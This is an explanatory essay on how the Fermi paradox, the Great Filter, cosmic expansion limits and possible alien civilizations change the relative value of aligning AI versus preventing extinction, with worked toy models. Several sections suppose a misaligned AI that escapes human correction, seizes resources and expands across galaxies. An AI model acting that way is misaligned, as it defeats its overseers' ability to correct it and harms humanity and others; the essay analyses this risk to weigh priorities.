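# How the Fermi paradox bears on the stakes of AI alignment

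## Background: the silent sky, the reachable universe and AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building advanced AI systems that pursue goals their makers would endorse or, more broadly, goals that reflect good values. The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else in a universe so large and old. The two subjects are connected because many people who worry about misaligned AI think the stakes extend well beyond Earth. If life from Earth could one day settle billions of galaxies, the goals of the AI systems running the settlement may determine how those galaxies are used. How much that matters depends partly on who else, if anyone, would have used them.

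People tend to confuse three questions: how much of the universe life from Earth could ever use, what would happen to those resources if we never reached them, and whether the silent sky is evidence about how dangerous AI is. Answering one does little to answer the others. For example, someone could be sure that every galaxy within reach is empty and still have no idea whether AI had anything to do with it.

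### The silent sky and the Great Filter

The Fermi observation is that we see no sign of civilizations beyond Earth, whatever explains it. It puzzles people because the galaxy has so many stars and is so old. The Milky Way holds about 250 billion stars. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) point out in *Eternity in six hours* that if even one in a billion had a planet with intelligent life, the galaxy would hold hundreds of intelligent species. Ships travelling well below light speed could settle the whole galactic disk in 50 million to a billion years, and the galaxy is around ten billion years old.

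*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) applies the same calculation to the whole universe. Its deliberately simple model has three inputs: how often a galaxy produces a wave of self-copying probes, how fast the wave moves, and how early the first one could start. If probes travel at a tenth of light speed and the first wave could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now even if only about one galaxy in a million had ever launched a wave. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. The model leaves out anything that might slow or stop a wave, so it constrains aggressive, self-copying expansion but puts no comparable limit on intelligent life that stays at home.

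The economist Robin Hanson gave the puzzle the form that most later writers use. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that fills the universe: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonization. Nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past light cone seems to have completed all nine. So somewhere along the path there is a Great Filter, one or more steps that almost nothing passes.

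A filter can explain the silent sky even if no single step is extremely improbable. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), a review that shares Hanson's title, gives an example of eleven steps, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance of passing all eleven is 10⁻²², and the observable universe has around 10²² stars, so we would expect about one success. Ten of the steps are behind us, and the eleventh is for a civilization to avoid destroying itself.

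Our prospects depend on whether the filter is early or late. If it is early, it lies before our present stage and we have already passed it. If most of it is late, between our stage and large-scale expansion into space, then nearly every civilization that gets as far as we have goes on to fail, and we should expect to fail too. Wilman and colleagues list nuclear war, pandemics and unaligned AI among the candidates for a late filter. Hanson thought evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that our stage is easier to reach, in which case more of the filter must still lie ahead.

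Hanson showed that the timing of past steps in the fossil record is only a limited guide to how hard they were. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick five locks, which would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar nearly always fails, but in the rare successful hour, the fourth and fifth locks take about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour each, even though the fifth is ten times harder. We are like someone looking back on that successful hour. Evenly spaced breakthroughs in Earth's history may suggest that some steps were hard, but we can't tell from them whether a step was a little too hard for the time available or a billion times too hard.

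Some astronomers object that there is no paradox, because the search for life elsewhere has barely begun. The objection seems fair for microbes or faint radio signals. Wilman and colleagues reply that the last step on Hanson's list is a colonization explosion, and that we would have noticed one.

### How much of the universe anyone could reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds our small group of galaxies together, but the gaps between such groups keep growing, and eventually they will grow too fast for light to cross. Most of the galaxies we can see are already permanently out of reach.

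Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how much is left. The trick is to measure distance on a grid that stretches along with space, so that each galaxy keeps roughly the same position. On that grid, light that set out at the Big Bang can travel 62.9 billion light years in total, even given infinite time. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which is the radius of the observable universe. The remaining 16.5 billion is the furthest that anything leaving Earth today could ever get. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of the observable universe that we could still affect is

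(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5%. By Ord's estimate that region contains some 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

This is an upper limit, since it assumes travel at the speed of light. The reachable universe, the region that probes launched from Earth could ever reach, is smaller. A craft that travels at a steady tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far, so it can reach a thousandth as much matter.

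The cosmic endowment is the part of all this matter and energy that Earth-originating life could use, and nobody knows how large that part is. Ord notes that about 98% of the matter is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and we have little idea how to use either. But a civilization might get much more energy from matter than it could by collecting starlight. Stars radiate away less than 0.1% of their mass, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give up 5.7% of its mass as light.

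The 4.5% figure also depends on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density forever. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which measures the expansion by mapping tens of millions of galaxies, cast some doubt on that assumption. *ΛCDM* (2025) puts the evidence for varying dark energy, from DESI combined with other data, at three to four standard deviations, which is suggestive but less than physicists usually require for a discovery. The collaboration will now test the result on its full dataset, according to *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*, a notice from the British research funder UKRI.

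If the result holds up, the future could be quite different. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one simple model and found a 93.8% probability, given the chosen data and starting assumptions, that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe collapse. *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026) raises a milder possibility, that the acceleration weakens and stops. Ord considers such a case, in which space keeps expanding without accelerating. Physics would then set no finite limit on the number of galaxies we could reach, but we would eventually meet other civilizations on every side, however rare they are, and they would limit how far we could spread.

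### Whether anyone could make the trip

A large reachable universe matters only if somebody could cross it. Armstrong and Sandberg approached this question through exploratory engineering, the search for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build.

Their scheme starts on Mercury. Automated machines mine the planet and build solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and power more mining. Each batch speeds up the next, so the whole planet is used up in about 31 years. The collectors then power launchers that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a replicator of about 30 grams, which brakes with a rocket, lands somewhere like an asteroid and builds more probes from what it finds. In the version that uses the most energy, with fusion rockets and a launch speed of 80% of light speed, the launches take the six hours of the Sun's output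 mentioned in the paper's title.

Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme reaches 116 million galaxies at 50% of light speed, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. These counts are well below Ord's 20 billion, partly because they include only bright galaxies and partly because the probes coast, losing speed relative to their surroundings as space expands.

Armstrong and Sandberg's conclusion leaves a very large margin for error in the details. Nobody has built a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from asteroid rock, and they concede that their numbers for fission rockets may be the least conservative part of the design. But even with a 500-ton replicator, the same fusion launches would need the Sun's output for 11,400 years, a very short time compared with the age of a galaxy. If the argument has a weak point, it is more likely to be the assumption that machines can do all of this unsupervised.

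If humans could send probes to other galaxies, other civilizations could send them to ours. Probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.5 million galaxies. That makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilizations.

### Why the size of the future comes into it

The idea that the size of the future dominates the stakes owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated what we lose while the stars go unused. The Virgo Supercluster, our local collection of galaxy groups, has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ for the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ possible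 lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

Readers who doubt that simulated minds count can use Bostrom's more cautious figure of more than 10¹³ lives lost a second, which assumes only ten billion biological humans per star. For comparison, *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion (10¹¹) people have ever lived.

Bostrom concluded from this that preventing catastrophe matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of delay would lose a tiny fraction of the total, while a catastrophe that stops us from ever expanding would lose all of it. He reckoned that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's later figures support the same conclusion. We lose about three galaxies a year to cosmic expansion, which is only one part in five billion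 of what we could reach. It would take some 50 million years to lose 1%.

Bostrom also conceded in a footnote that the bigger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that a civilization from elsewhere won't have colonized significant parts of it before we arrive. The 2003 argument needed only one supercluster, so it didn't depend on resolving this question, but we have to address it if we include billions of galaxies in the stakes.

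### Where alignment comes in

The travellers in all these scenarios are mostly machines, so it matters what those machines are trying to do. Armstrong and Sandberg include an AI in their 30-gram payload, Hanson expected the fastest colonists to be "machine intelligences", and Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers would not endorse and good values would not justify. It might survive us and use the galaxies itself, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave them to any other civilizations. An AI with almost any large goal would have a reason to acquire more matter and energy, because they would help it achieve that goal. Hanson similarly argues that even people addicted to virtual reality would want more mass and energy to run better computers. If a misaligned AI became too capable for humans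 to correct, it would keep pursuing whatever goals it had at that point.

Ord warns that the values of a civilization spread across billions of years may drift until something quite different has replaced them. Software can partly avoid this by copying its goals exactly into every probe and checking the copies against each other. A goal that a developer got slightly wrong this century could then, in principle, govern what happens a billion light years away. The same copying and checking could also preserve good values. The case for cosmic stakes depends heavily on advanced AI having goals this fixed and far-reaching, which is uncertain.

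### Expanding and quiet civilizations

Whether anyone else might use the galaxies depends more on what other civilizations do than on how many there are. An expanding civilization spreads at a sizeable fraction of light speed and keeps what it takes. Much of the literature calls such civilizations "grabby", and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* adds that they make visible changes to the space they control. A quiet civilization neither expands on a large scale nor makes changes visible from far away. Ten thousand quiet civilizations might leave nearly every galaxy to us, but a single expanding one would not if it were close enough.

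Hanson objects to explaining the silent sky by assuming that every civilization is quiet, because expansion takes only a few volunteers. Even if most members of a civilization would rather stay home, some will go if their society lets people act on different views. The explanation therefore requires nearly every faction in every civilization to stay quiet. A government with total control might enforce that within its own civilization, but it is hard to see why every civilization's government would.

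A silent sky doesn't rule out distant expanding civilizations, because we see far-off regions as they were when their light left them. A civilization spreading towards us at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance by the time we could detect it, and the closer its speed to that of light, the shorter our warning. Ord adds that a patient civilization could stay hidden until it reached its neighbours by putting off its visible projects in each galaxy. The Fermi observation is therefore much better evidence about whether any civilization has reached our part of the universe than about whether one is on the way.

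### Reasoning from a single example

Since we can't go and look for other civilizations, much of the debate is about what we can infer from the one we know. Two rules for making this inference give different answers, as a small example shows.

Suppose a coin toss settled which of two worlds exists. One contains a single civilization like ours, and the other contains 100 of them, all the same size and too far apart to see each other. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they imply. The second world contains 100 times as many such observers, so its probability rises from one half to 100/101, or about 99%.

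The self-sampling assumption (SSA) instead treats us as a random draw from the observers of some class that actually exist. In either of these worlds, a random draw would certainly land on somebody in our situation, so SSA leaves the odds even. The choice of class starts to matter when a world also contains observers unlike us. The crowded world might, for example, contain 900 more civilizations of the same size, all of which can see neighbours. If they belong to the class, a random draw there lands on somebody in our situation only one time in ten, and SSA cuts the probability of the crowded world to about 9%. SIA still gives 99%, because the number of observers in our situation hasn't changed.

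What we should do about it also depends on our decision theory and our ethics. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act indicates about others who decide as we do. In the crowded world, a causal reasoner on Earth who chooses well improves one civilization, while an evidential reasoner also takes the choice as a sign that the other 99 like ours are choosing well. In ethics, the total view defines an outcome's value as the sum of the wellbeing in it, and the average view defines it as the average wellbeing. A thousand extra galaxies of people exactly as happy as everyone else would be an enormous gain on the total view but no gain on the average view.

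### The assumption underneath

The debate assumes that the far future matters and that people alive now can influence it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) challenges only the second assumption. If every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, then eliminating this century's risk adds, in expectation, only one century's worth of value, because all the later risks remain. Thorstad argues that if present risk is high, reducing it can have astronomical value only under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is probably false.

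Ord expects independent settlements around many stars to make a civilization much harder to destroy. Spreading out protects best against local disasters such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic, and less well against a misaligned AI, which could travel between the stars as fast as the settlers do.

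## Does being alone raise the value of aligning AI?

If we are alone, no other civilization will use the galaxies within our reach, so any resources we fail to put to good use there will never do anyone any good. It therefore seems natural to conclude that aligning AI matters more than it otherwise would.

The conclusion is roughly right, but the second step is a better argument for avoiding extinction than for aligning AI. Suppose a pandemic kills everyone. If other civilizations are on their way, they will eventually settle many of the galaxies we would have settled, which makes up for part of the loss. If we are alone, nothing makes up for it. Now suppose a misaligned AI kills everyone and settles those galaxies itself. It keeps them permanently, so nothing makes up for the loss even if other civilizations exist.

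The first step also requires that the galaxy stay empty. A galaxy that is empty today might produce a civilization in three billion years, and that would count as someone else using the resources. Earth might also produce another civilization. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the universe may not stay empty if humanity goes extinct. Some animals would probably survive us, and they would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve a technological civilization.

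The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen discussed this possibility in a written online debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). MacAskill described a catastrophe that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no technological species ever evolves again and life on Earth dies out within a billion years or so. He tentatively estimated a 1% to 5% chance that we pass the point of no return for this scenario this century. Mogensen thought it reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces the kind of culture that accumulates technology over generations, in which case nothing on Earth would replace us. We know of only one species that has developed such a culture, so it's hard to be confident either way. Even if we are alone in the universe, another technological species could evolve on Earth after us.

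The third step could mean either that more depends on alignment if we are alone than if the universe is crowded, or that more depends on alignment than on survival. Simple algebra shows that being alone supports the first claim and undermines the second.

### The stakes with and without neighbours

Let R be the resources we would take if we expanded. Each unit is worth v if aligned AI uses it, m if misaligned AI uses it, and a if another civilization uses it. Unused resources are worth nothing. The replaceable share, q, is the fraction of R that other civilizations would take if we never expanded.

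If aligned AI expands from Earth, the resources produce Rv. If misaligned AI expands, they produce Rm. If we go extinct and nothing expands from Earth, others take qR and produce qRa with it, while the rest produces nothing. What other civilizations do outside R is the same in every outcome, so we can ignore it. Subtracting one outcome from another gives:

- aligned expansion instead of misaligned expansion: R(v − m)
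- aligned expansion instead of extinction: R(v − qa)
- misaligned expansion instead of extinction: R(m − qa)

The replaceable share matters only in the comparisons with extinction. Aligned and misaligned AI would take the same galaxies, so what others might have done with those galaxies doesn't affect the choice between the two kinds of AI.

Suppose the whole reachable universe is 100 units, with v = 1, m = 0 and a = 1. Misaligned AI then produces nothing of value, and other civilizations do as much good as aligned AI would. If we are alone, R = 100 and q = 0. For a crowded universe, we can use R = 5 and q = 0.64, from Lukas Finnveden's 2019 simulation of how civilizations spread.

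| | Alone (R = 100, q = 0) | Crowded (R = 5, q = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instead of misaligned expansion | 100 | 5 |
| Aligned expansion instead of extinction | 100 | 1.8 |
| Misaligned expansion instead of extinction | 0 | −3.2 |

Being alone makes alignment worth 20 times as much as in the crowded universe, and survival about 56 times as much. But alignment matters more relative to survival in the crowded universe. If we are alone, misaligned AI and extinction are equally bad, while in the crowded universe, preventing misaligned expansion is worth about 2.8 times as much as preventing extinction. That ratio matters to someone who has already decided to protect the far future and is choosing between AI alignment and pandemic prevention. The absolute figures matter more to someone who is still deciding whether the far future should outweigh problems like malaria.

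The −3.2 means that expansion by a misaligned AI is worse than no expansion, because the AI takes 3.2 units of resources from civilizations that would have used them well.

The figures for survival are too high because survivors might still build misaligned AI. Let c be the chance that our AI is aligned, given that something expands from Earth. Preventing extinction is then worth R(cv + (1 − c)m − qa). If c is 0.5, that is 50 units if we are alone and −0.7 in the crowded universe. With these values, preventing extinction in the crowded universe does good on balance only if c is above 0.64, which is also the value of q. This doesn't justify welcoming a pandemic, because the calculation leaves out the billions of people alive now and assumes that aliens we know nothing about would do as much good as an AI that shares our values. But it does show how much the usual case for survival depends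 on assuming that nobody would replace us.

Finnveden set out most of this in 2019. He wrote the expected value of our future as sp(v − qa), where s is the space we would get, p is the chance that we survive long enough to get it, and v is the average value of what we would do with it, allowing for the chance that misaligned AI is in charge. Raising v by one unit adds sp, which doesn't depend on q. The gain from raising p is proportional to s(v − qa), which shrinks as q grows. With q = 0.64 and a = v, work on survival is worth 36% of what it would be worth if we ignored what other civilizations do. Separating m from v, as in the table, makes it easier to see that misaligned expansion can be worse than extinction.

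### Where "three times as good" comes from

A 2019 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, applied Finnveden's estimates to AI. In *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, the original poster suspected that rogue AI was worse than other ways of going extinct. They imagined one advanced civilization for every 100 galaxies, each able to reach its own galaxies and its neighbours'. If engineered disease or nanotechnology destroyed our civilization, a neighbour could eventually move into our 100 galaxies and do something worthwhile with them. A rogue AI would probably take those galaxies and keep the neighbours out.

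In one reply, Finnveden's main estimate was that, without us, other civilizations would eventually reach about 70% of the space we would claim, and the other 30% would stay empty. If we value empty space the same as space controlled by misaligned AI, and other civilizations the same as our own, then preventing misaligned AI is about three times as good as preventing extinction.

This follows from dividing R(v − m) by R(v − qa). R cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on how much of the universe we would get. With m = 0 and a = v it becomes 1/(1 − q), which is 3.3 when q is 0.7 and 2.8 when q is 0.64.

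The ratio changes quite a lot under other assumptions. With q still at 0.64, it falls to 1.5 if other civilizations would do half as much good as we would. If they would do as much good as us but misaligned AI produces a fifth of the value that aligned AI would, the ratio is 2.2. If misaligned AI instead does harm half as large as the good aligned AI would do, the ratio is 4.2. "Three times" is therefore a reasonable summary of one set of assumptions, not a measurement.

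The reply also assumed that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If latecomers could take galaxies by force, a misaligned AI might lose its share to someone with better values, or take far more than its share.

Another participant in the 2019 thread doubted that every AI catastrophe would end in expansion. In the best-known scenario, a single superintelligent agent kills everyone and then spreads through space to gather resources. The participant thought this would be a serious obstacle to other civilizations, but wasn't willing to put more than 90% on any such detail of a catastrophe caused by technology not yet built. The doubt seems fair. If a misaligned AI has only an even chance of expanding, and otherwise leaves space as empty as a pandemic would, the ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

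"Evidential cooperation in large worlds" offers a reason to care about how our AI affects alien civilisations, even if their values are quite unlike ours. The idea relies on evidential decision theory. If we take other value systems into account when we choose, that is evidence that agents elsewhere who reason as we do are taking ours into account. One way to take others' values into account is to stop our AI from seizing galaxies they would have used. People who accept causal decision theory have no reason to be moved by this argument.

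### MacAskill and Ord on whether anyone would replace us

In 2023 MacAskill and Ord discussed how much replacement matters, prompted by Ord's chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The chapter represents the future as a curve whose height is the value humanity produces at a given time. The area under the curve is the total value of our future, which equals the average height multiplied by the duration. We can improve the future by making it last longer or by raising the average.

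MacAskill replied in a comment, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, that on some plausible views either survival or the quality of the future is much more important than the other. Survival matters more if there is a low ceiling on value that nearly every surviving civilization would reach, or if survivors are very likely to converge on the right values. Quality matters more if another civilization about as good as ours would use the resources we would have used.

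To show how much this could matter, MacAskill described a view that someone could reasonably hold. On this view, there is a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth if humans went extinct, and a 90% chance that civilizations from elsewhere would settle the star systems we would ultimately have settled. If the two are independent and either would be enough to replace us, the chance that nobody does is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the expected value of q is 0.99. If the replacements are as good as we are, and misaligned AI is worthless, alignment is worth a hundred times as much as survival. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change what the resources are used for, since somebody would use them anyway.

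MacAskill didn't present these figures as estimates, and Mogensen's doubts about evolution repeating itself are a reason to think the first one is too high. But the example shows that the ratio rises steeply as q approaches 1, from about 3 when q is 0.64 to 100 when q is 0.99.

MacAskill also pointed out that we can still make the future better or worse if we fail at alignment, since an AI that promotes suffering is much worse than one that fills space with something valueless. So m can be negative in the formulas. If m = −1, alignment is worth 200 units in the empty universe and survival is worth 100, so alignment can matter more than survival even if there is nobody else for the AI to displace.

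*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) quotes a reply in which Ord agreed that other civilizations can change things and gave two reasons for having left them out. First, several civilizations could interact in many ways, and it isn't clear which model is best. Second, Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe, though a crowded universe is still "quite a plausible possibility".

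That belief fits with *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, an earlier paper by Ord, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler. They argued that our failure to detect aliens seems paradoxical only if we are overconfident about how often life and intelligence arise. Once the calculation reflects how little we know about each step, it gives a large probability of little or no alien life, even using the optimistic estimates in the literature.

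MacAskill and Ord therefore seem to disagree more about the facts than about ethics. If Ord is right about the facts, q is close to zero unless another species on Earth would take our place, and survival and alignment both have enormous stakes.

There is also a disagreement about what the curve should count, and it matters. In the same comment thread, Ord explained that the curve measures only the value we affect through our choices, so it naturally drops to zero when we go extinct. Ord also considered a curve that tracks our effects on all beings and noted that, surprisingly, it might not stay at zero after we are gone. Ord preferred the simpler version, arguing that we should use a set-up that is easier to analyse if it recommends the same actions.

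It leads to the same actions in an empty universe but may not in a crowded one, because what other civilizations get depends on whether we are there. In R(v − qa), qa is the value that continues after our extinction. A model that sets qa to zero will treat extinction and a valueless misaligned AI as equally bad, when the AI is worse by 3.2 units in the example above.

MacAskill also argued that we lose more by delaying if other civilizations exist. He calculated that if we would meet expanding civilizations in a billion years, each year of delay loses us about a millionth of the accessible resources to them. That is thousands of times more than we lose to cosmic expansion, but still too little to be a good reason to hurry. A ten-year pause to work on alignment would lose one part in 100,000 of the resources, and it would make up for that loss if it raised the chance of aligned AI by a thousandth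 of a percentage point.

### What replacement does to the case for caution

Maxwell Tabarrok drew a more radical conclusion in 2022. In his argument, as Riché quotes it, longtermists assume that intelligent or morally valuable life rarely forms. If we find evidence that it forms more often, he argues, people who care about the far future and about beings of every kind should worry less about protecting humanity from existential risk and accept "higher volatility paths into the future".

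Tabarrok was revising a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys the whole future. Tabarrok replied that if other civilizations would fill the universe with just as much value, there is little long-run difference between the three outcomes, and the immediate deaths matter most. In the notation used here, this is the case where q = 1 and a = v, so R(v − qa) is zero.

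The logic seems sound when the bad outcome is quiet extinction. Suppose we can choose a cautious path that is certain to achieve 90% of the value of aligned expansion, or a bold path with an 80% chance of achieving all of it and a 20% chance of extinction. If we are alone, caution gives 90 units and boldness gives 80. In the crowded universe, caution gives 4.5 units and boldness gives slightly more, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 4.64, because others take over part of our share if we fail.

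If the bad outcome is a misaligned AI that expands, the consolation disappears. Boldness then gives 0.8 × 5 = 4, while caution still gives 4.5. So a crowded universe may be a reason to take more risks with some technologies, but Tabarrok's argument needs an exception for AI that might expand and keep everyone else out.

In *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead*, the entrepreneur and podcaster Jim Rutt (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He considers four cases: we are alone, others exist and are reachable in principle, others exist but we can't detect them, or others arose and destroyed themselves. If we are alone, our extinction would remove the only beings known to reflect on the universe. If others exist, the loss would be only partial. Even if most civilizations destroy themselves, another species may succeed where we failed, which Rutt finds "cold comfort".

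Rutt nevertheless thinks we should behave in much the same way in all four cases. A civilization a hundred light years away couldn't answer a message in time to help with decisions we make in the next few decades, so in practice we have to solve our problems ourselves. We would lose little by wrongly treating humanity as irreplaceable, but we might lose everything by relying on others to carry on if there aren't any.

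This is a good argument for taking survival seriously under uncertainty, but it is less useful for deciding what to work on. Rutt lists misaligned AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together as threats, which makes sense if we are alone and misaligned AI is worthless. In a crowded universe, a misaligned AI would also take from others, and we would overlook that harm if we always acted as if we were alone. Much more is at stake if the universe is otherwise empty, so that case might still dominate our decisions, depending on how we weigh the two cases.

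Rutt also values each civilization as unrepeatable, which the formulas leave out. When one dies, something is lost even if another settles the same galaxies. We could add a fixed amount, u, for whatever only humanity could contribute. If misaligned AI would destroy that contribution as surely as a pandemic would, we add u to the value of both alignment and survival, and the ratio in the crowded universe becomes (5 + u)/(1.8 + u). With u = 5, the ratio falls from 2.8 to about 1.5, so the more we value humanity for its own sake, the less it matters who would settle the galaxies in our place.

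### Three reasons to discount the result

Some people think that only those who are alive now, or who will exist whatever we do, matter morally. They have no reason to change their priorities because of the table. A pandemic that kills everyone and a misaligned AI that kills everyone are equally bad for the people killed, whoever ends up with the galaxies. Lukas Gloor, who took part in the debate that Tremlett hosted, also noted that many people's life goals don't require vast resources, so a very good future confined to the solar system would do well by their standards. Giving present people some extra weight, but not all of it, adds a fixed amount to both sides of the comparison, as with u.

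A second reason is that a factor of 20 is small next to our other uncertainties. Bostrom's two estimates of the lives we lose for each second of delay, one counting simulated minds and the other only biological humans, differ by about 15 orders of magnitude. Ord thinks there is a real possibility that the whole future is worth more than a billion billion times as much as the next century, and a twentieth of that is still 50 million billion. Finnveden made much the same point, and it seems right. If the size of the future was a good reason to care about alignment when we thought we were alone, it is still a good reason if we get only 5% of the reachable universe. But uncertainty about that size doesn't affect the comparison between alignment and survival, because the size multiplies the value of both and cancels out, while q remains.

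The third reason is that value may not grow in proportion to resources. In the 2025 debate, MacAskill described a flourishing society, free of war and with Earth restored to a natural paradise, that stays in the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if value is proportional to resources, this society might achieve less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill found that very hard to believe, and also thought it would be problematic to give up such a society for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who agrees should think that 20 times the resources are worth less than ten times as much. Since R is 20 times as large when we are alone, the table would then exaggerate how much being alone raises the stakes.

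How much it exaggerates depends on where the diminishing returns apply. Suppose first that they apply to each civilization separately, and that a civilization's value is the square root of the resources it uses well. If we are alone, alignment is worth √100 = 10. In the crowded universe it is worth √5, or about 2.24, so being alone raises the stakes by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20. The case for putting alignment ahead of survival also nearly disappears, because a large civilization gains so little from a few more galaxies that it hardly makes up for losing us. If we go extinct and a neighbour that already has 100 units acquires 3.2 of ours, its value rises only from 10 to about 10.16. Our survival is then worth about 2.08 and alignment 2.24, a ratio of less than 1.1.

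Now suppose that diminishing returns apply to the total value in the universe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that if alien civilizations already produce a great deal of value, anything we add is a small change to a large total. Over small changes, even a curve with diminishing returns is nearly a straight line. If others have 10,000 units whatever we do, and we take the square root of the total, then aligned instead of misaligned AI adds about 0.025, and aligned expansion instead of extinction adds about 0.009. The ratio is back to 2.8. But aligning AI is still worth 10 if we are alone, so being alone now raises the stakes of alignment by a factor of 400, far more than the 20 in the table.

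This second version is suspect because it makes what we ought to do today depend on how well civilizations we will never meet are doing, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls absurd. Applying the returns to each civilization separately avoids most of that problem, but then replacement by a large neighbour gives us little reason to put alignment ahead of survival.

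## How much of the reachable universe other expanding civilizations would leave us

In the last section's crowded universe, we would get 5% of the space we could reach, and other civilizations would take 64% of that share if we did not. Both numbers come from Finnveden's simulation. Other models' estimates of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe range from below 0.1% to as high as 95%. These models all start from the observation that we see no other civilizations, and they disagree mostly about what to infer from our own existence.

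### Why we might not see them

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, calculates how likely we are to see a fast-expanding civilization before it arrives. Light that left on any given past date has had time to reach us from everywhere within some sphere. Probes that left on the same date, travelling at a fraction v of light speed, could have reached us only from a smaller sphere inside it, with v times the radius and v³ times the volume. If a civilization had started expanding inside the smaller sphere on that date, it would already be here, and we would probably never have evolved.

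Any civilization we can see must have started in the outer shell, which makes up 1 − v³ of the sphere's volume, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The shell is 87.5% of the sphere if civilizations expand at half the speed of light, 27% at 90%, and 3% at 99%. If expansion is that fast, nearly every civilization close enough to see would also have been close enough to prevent us from existing.

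The same reasoning gives a rough lower limit on expansion speed. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculate that the regions other civilizations control would typically look much larger than the full moon, so we could hardly have missed a civilization that had visibly changed its galaxies. We see none, which suggests that such civilizations are either rare or expand faster than about a third of light speed. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, puts them on the order of a billion light years away.

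Expanding civilizations might also be hard to see. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. The survey could have missed a machine civilization that used 1%. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues for this reason that the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence against expansion than Hanson and colleagues assume. That seems right, but faintness doesn't explain why nobody has arrived here. Hanson and colleagues also allow for faint civilizations. Their model still works as long as we would notice being inside another civilization's territory, although they can then no longer infer how fast civilizations expand.

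### The case that we are alone

A toy example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* shows why we should never have been confident that our galaxy contains other civilizations. Suppose nine factors determine whether intelligent life arises around a star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we multiply the nine averages of 0.1, we get one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, more than a fifth of the simulated galaxies are empty. A few low draws are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare, and multiplying the averages leaves out that possibility.

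The paper's full calculation uses the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. The least certain factor is how often life begins. The paper models this rate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting mean is 27 million civilizations per galaxy, but the median is 0.32. The calculation gives a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we have not detected any other civilizations.

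How much the empty sky raises that figure depends on what we think it shows. The chance rises to 39% if it shows only that a thousand stars have no detectable civilization, to 54% if we use the survey of galaxies instead, and to 85% if it shows that nobody has ever permanently settled our part of the galaxy. The last figure seems the most relevant here, since only civilizations that settle could take galaxies from us.

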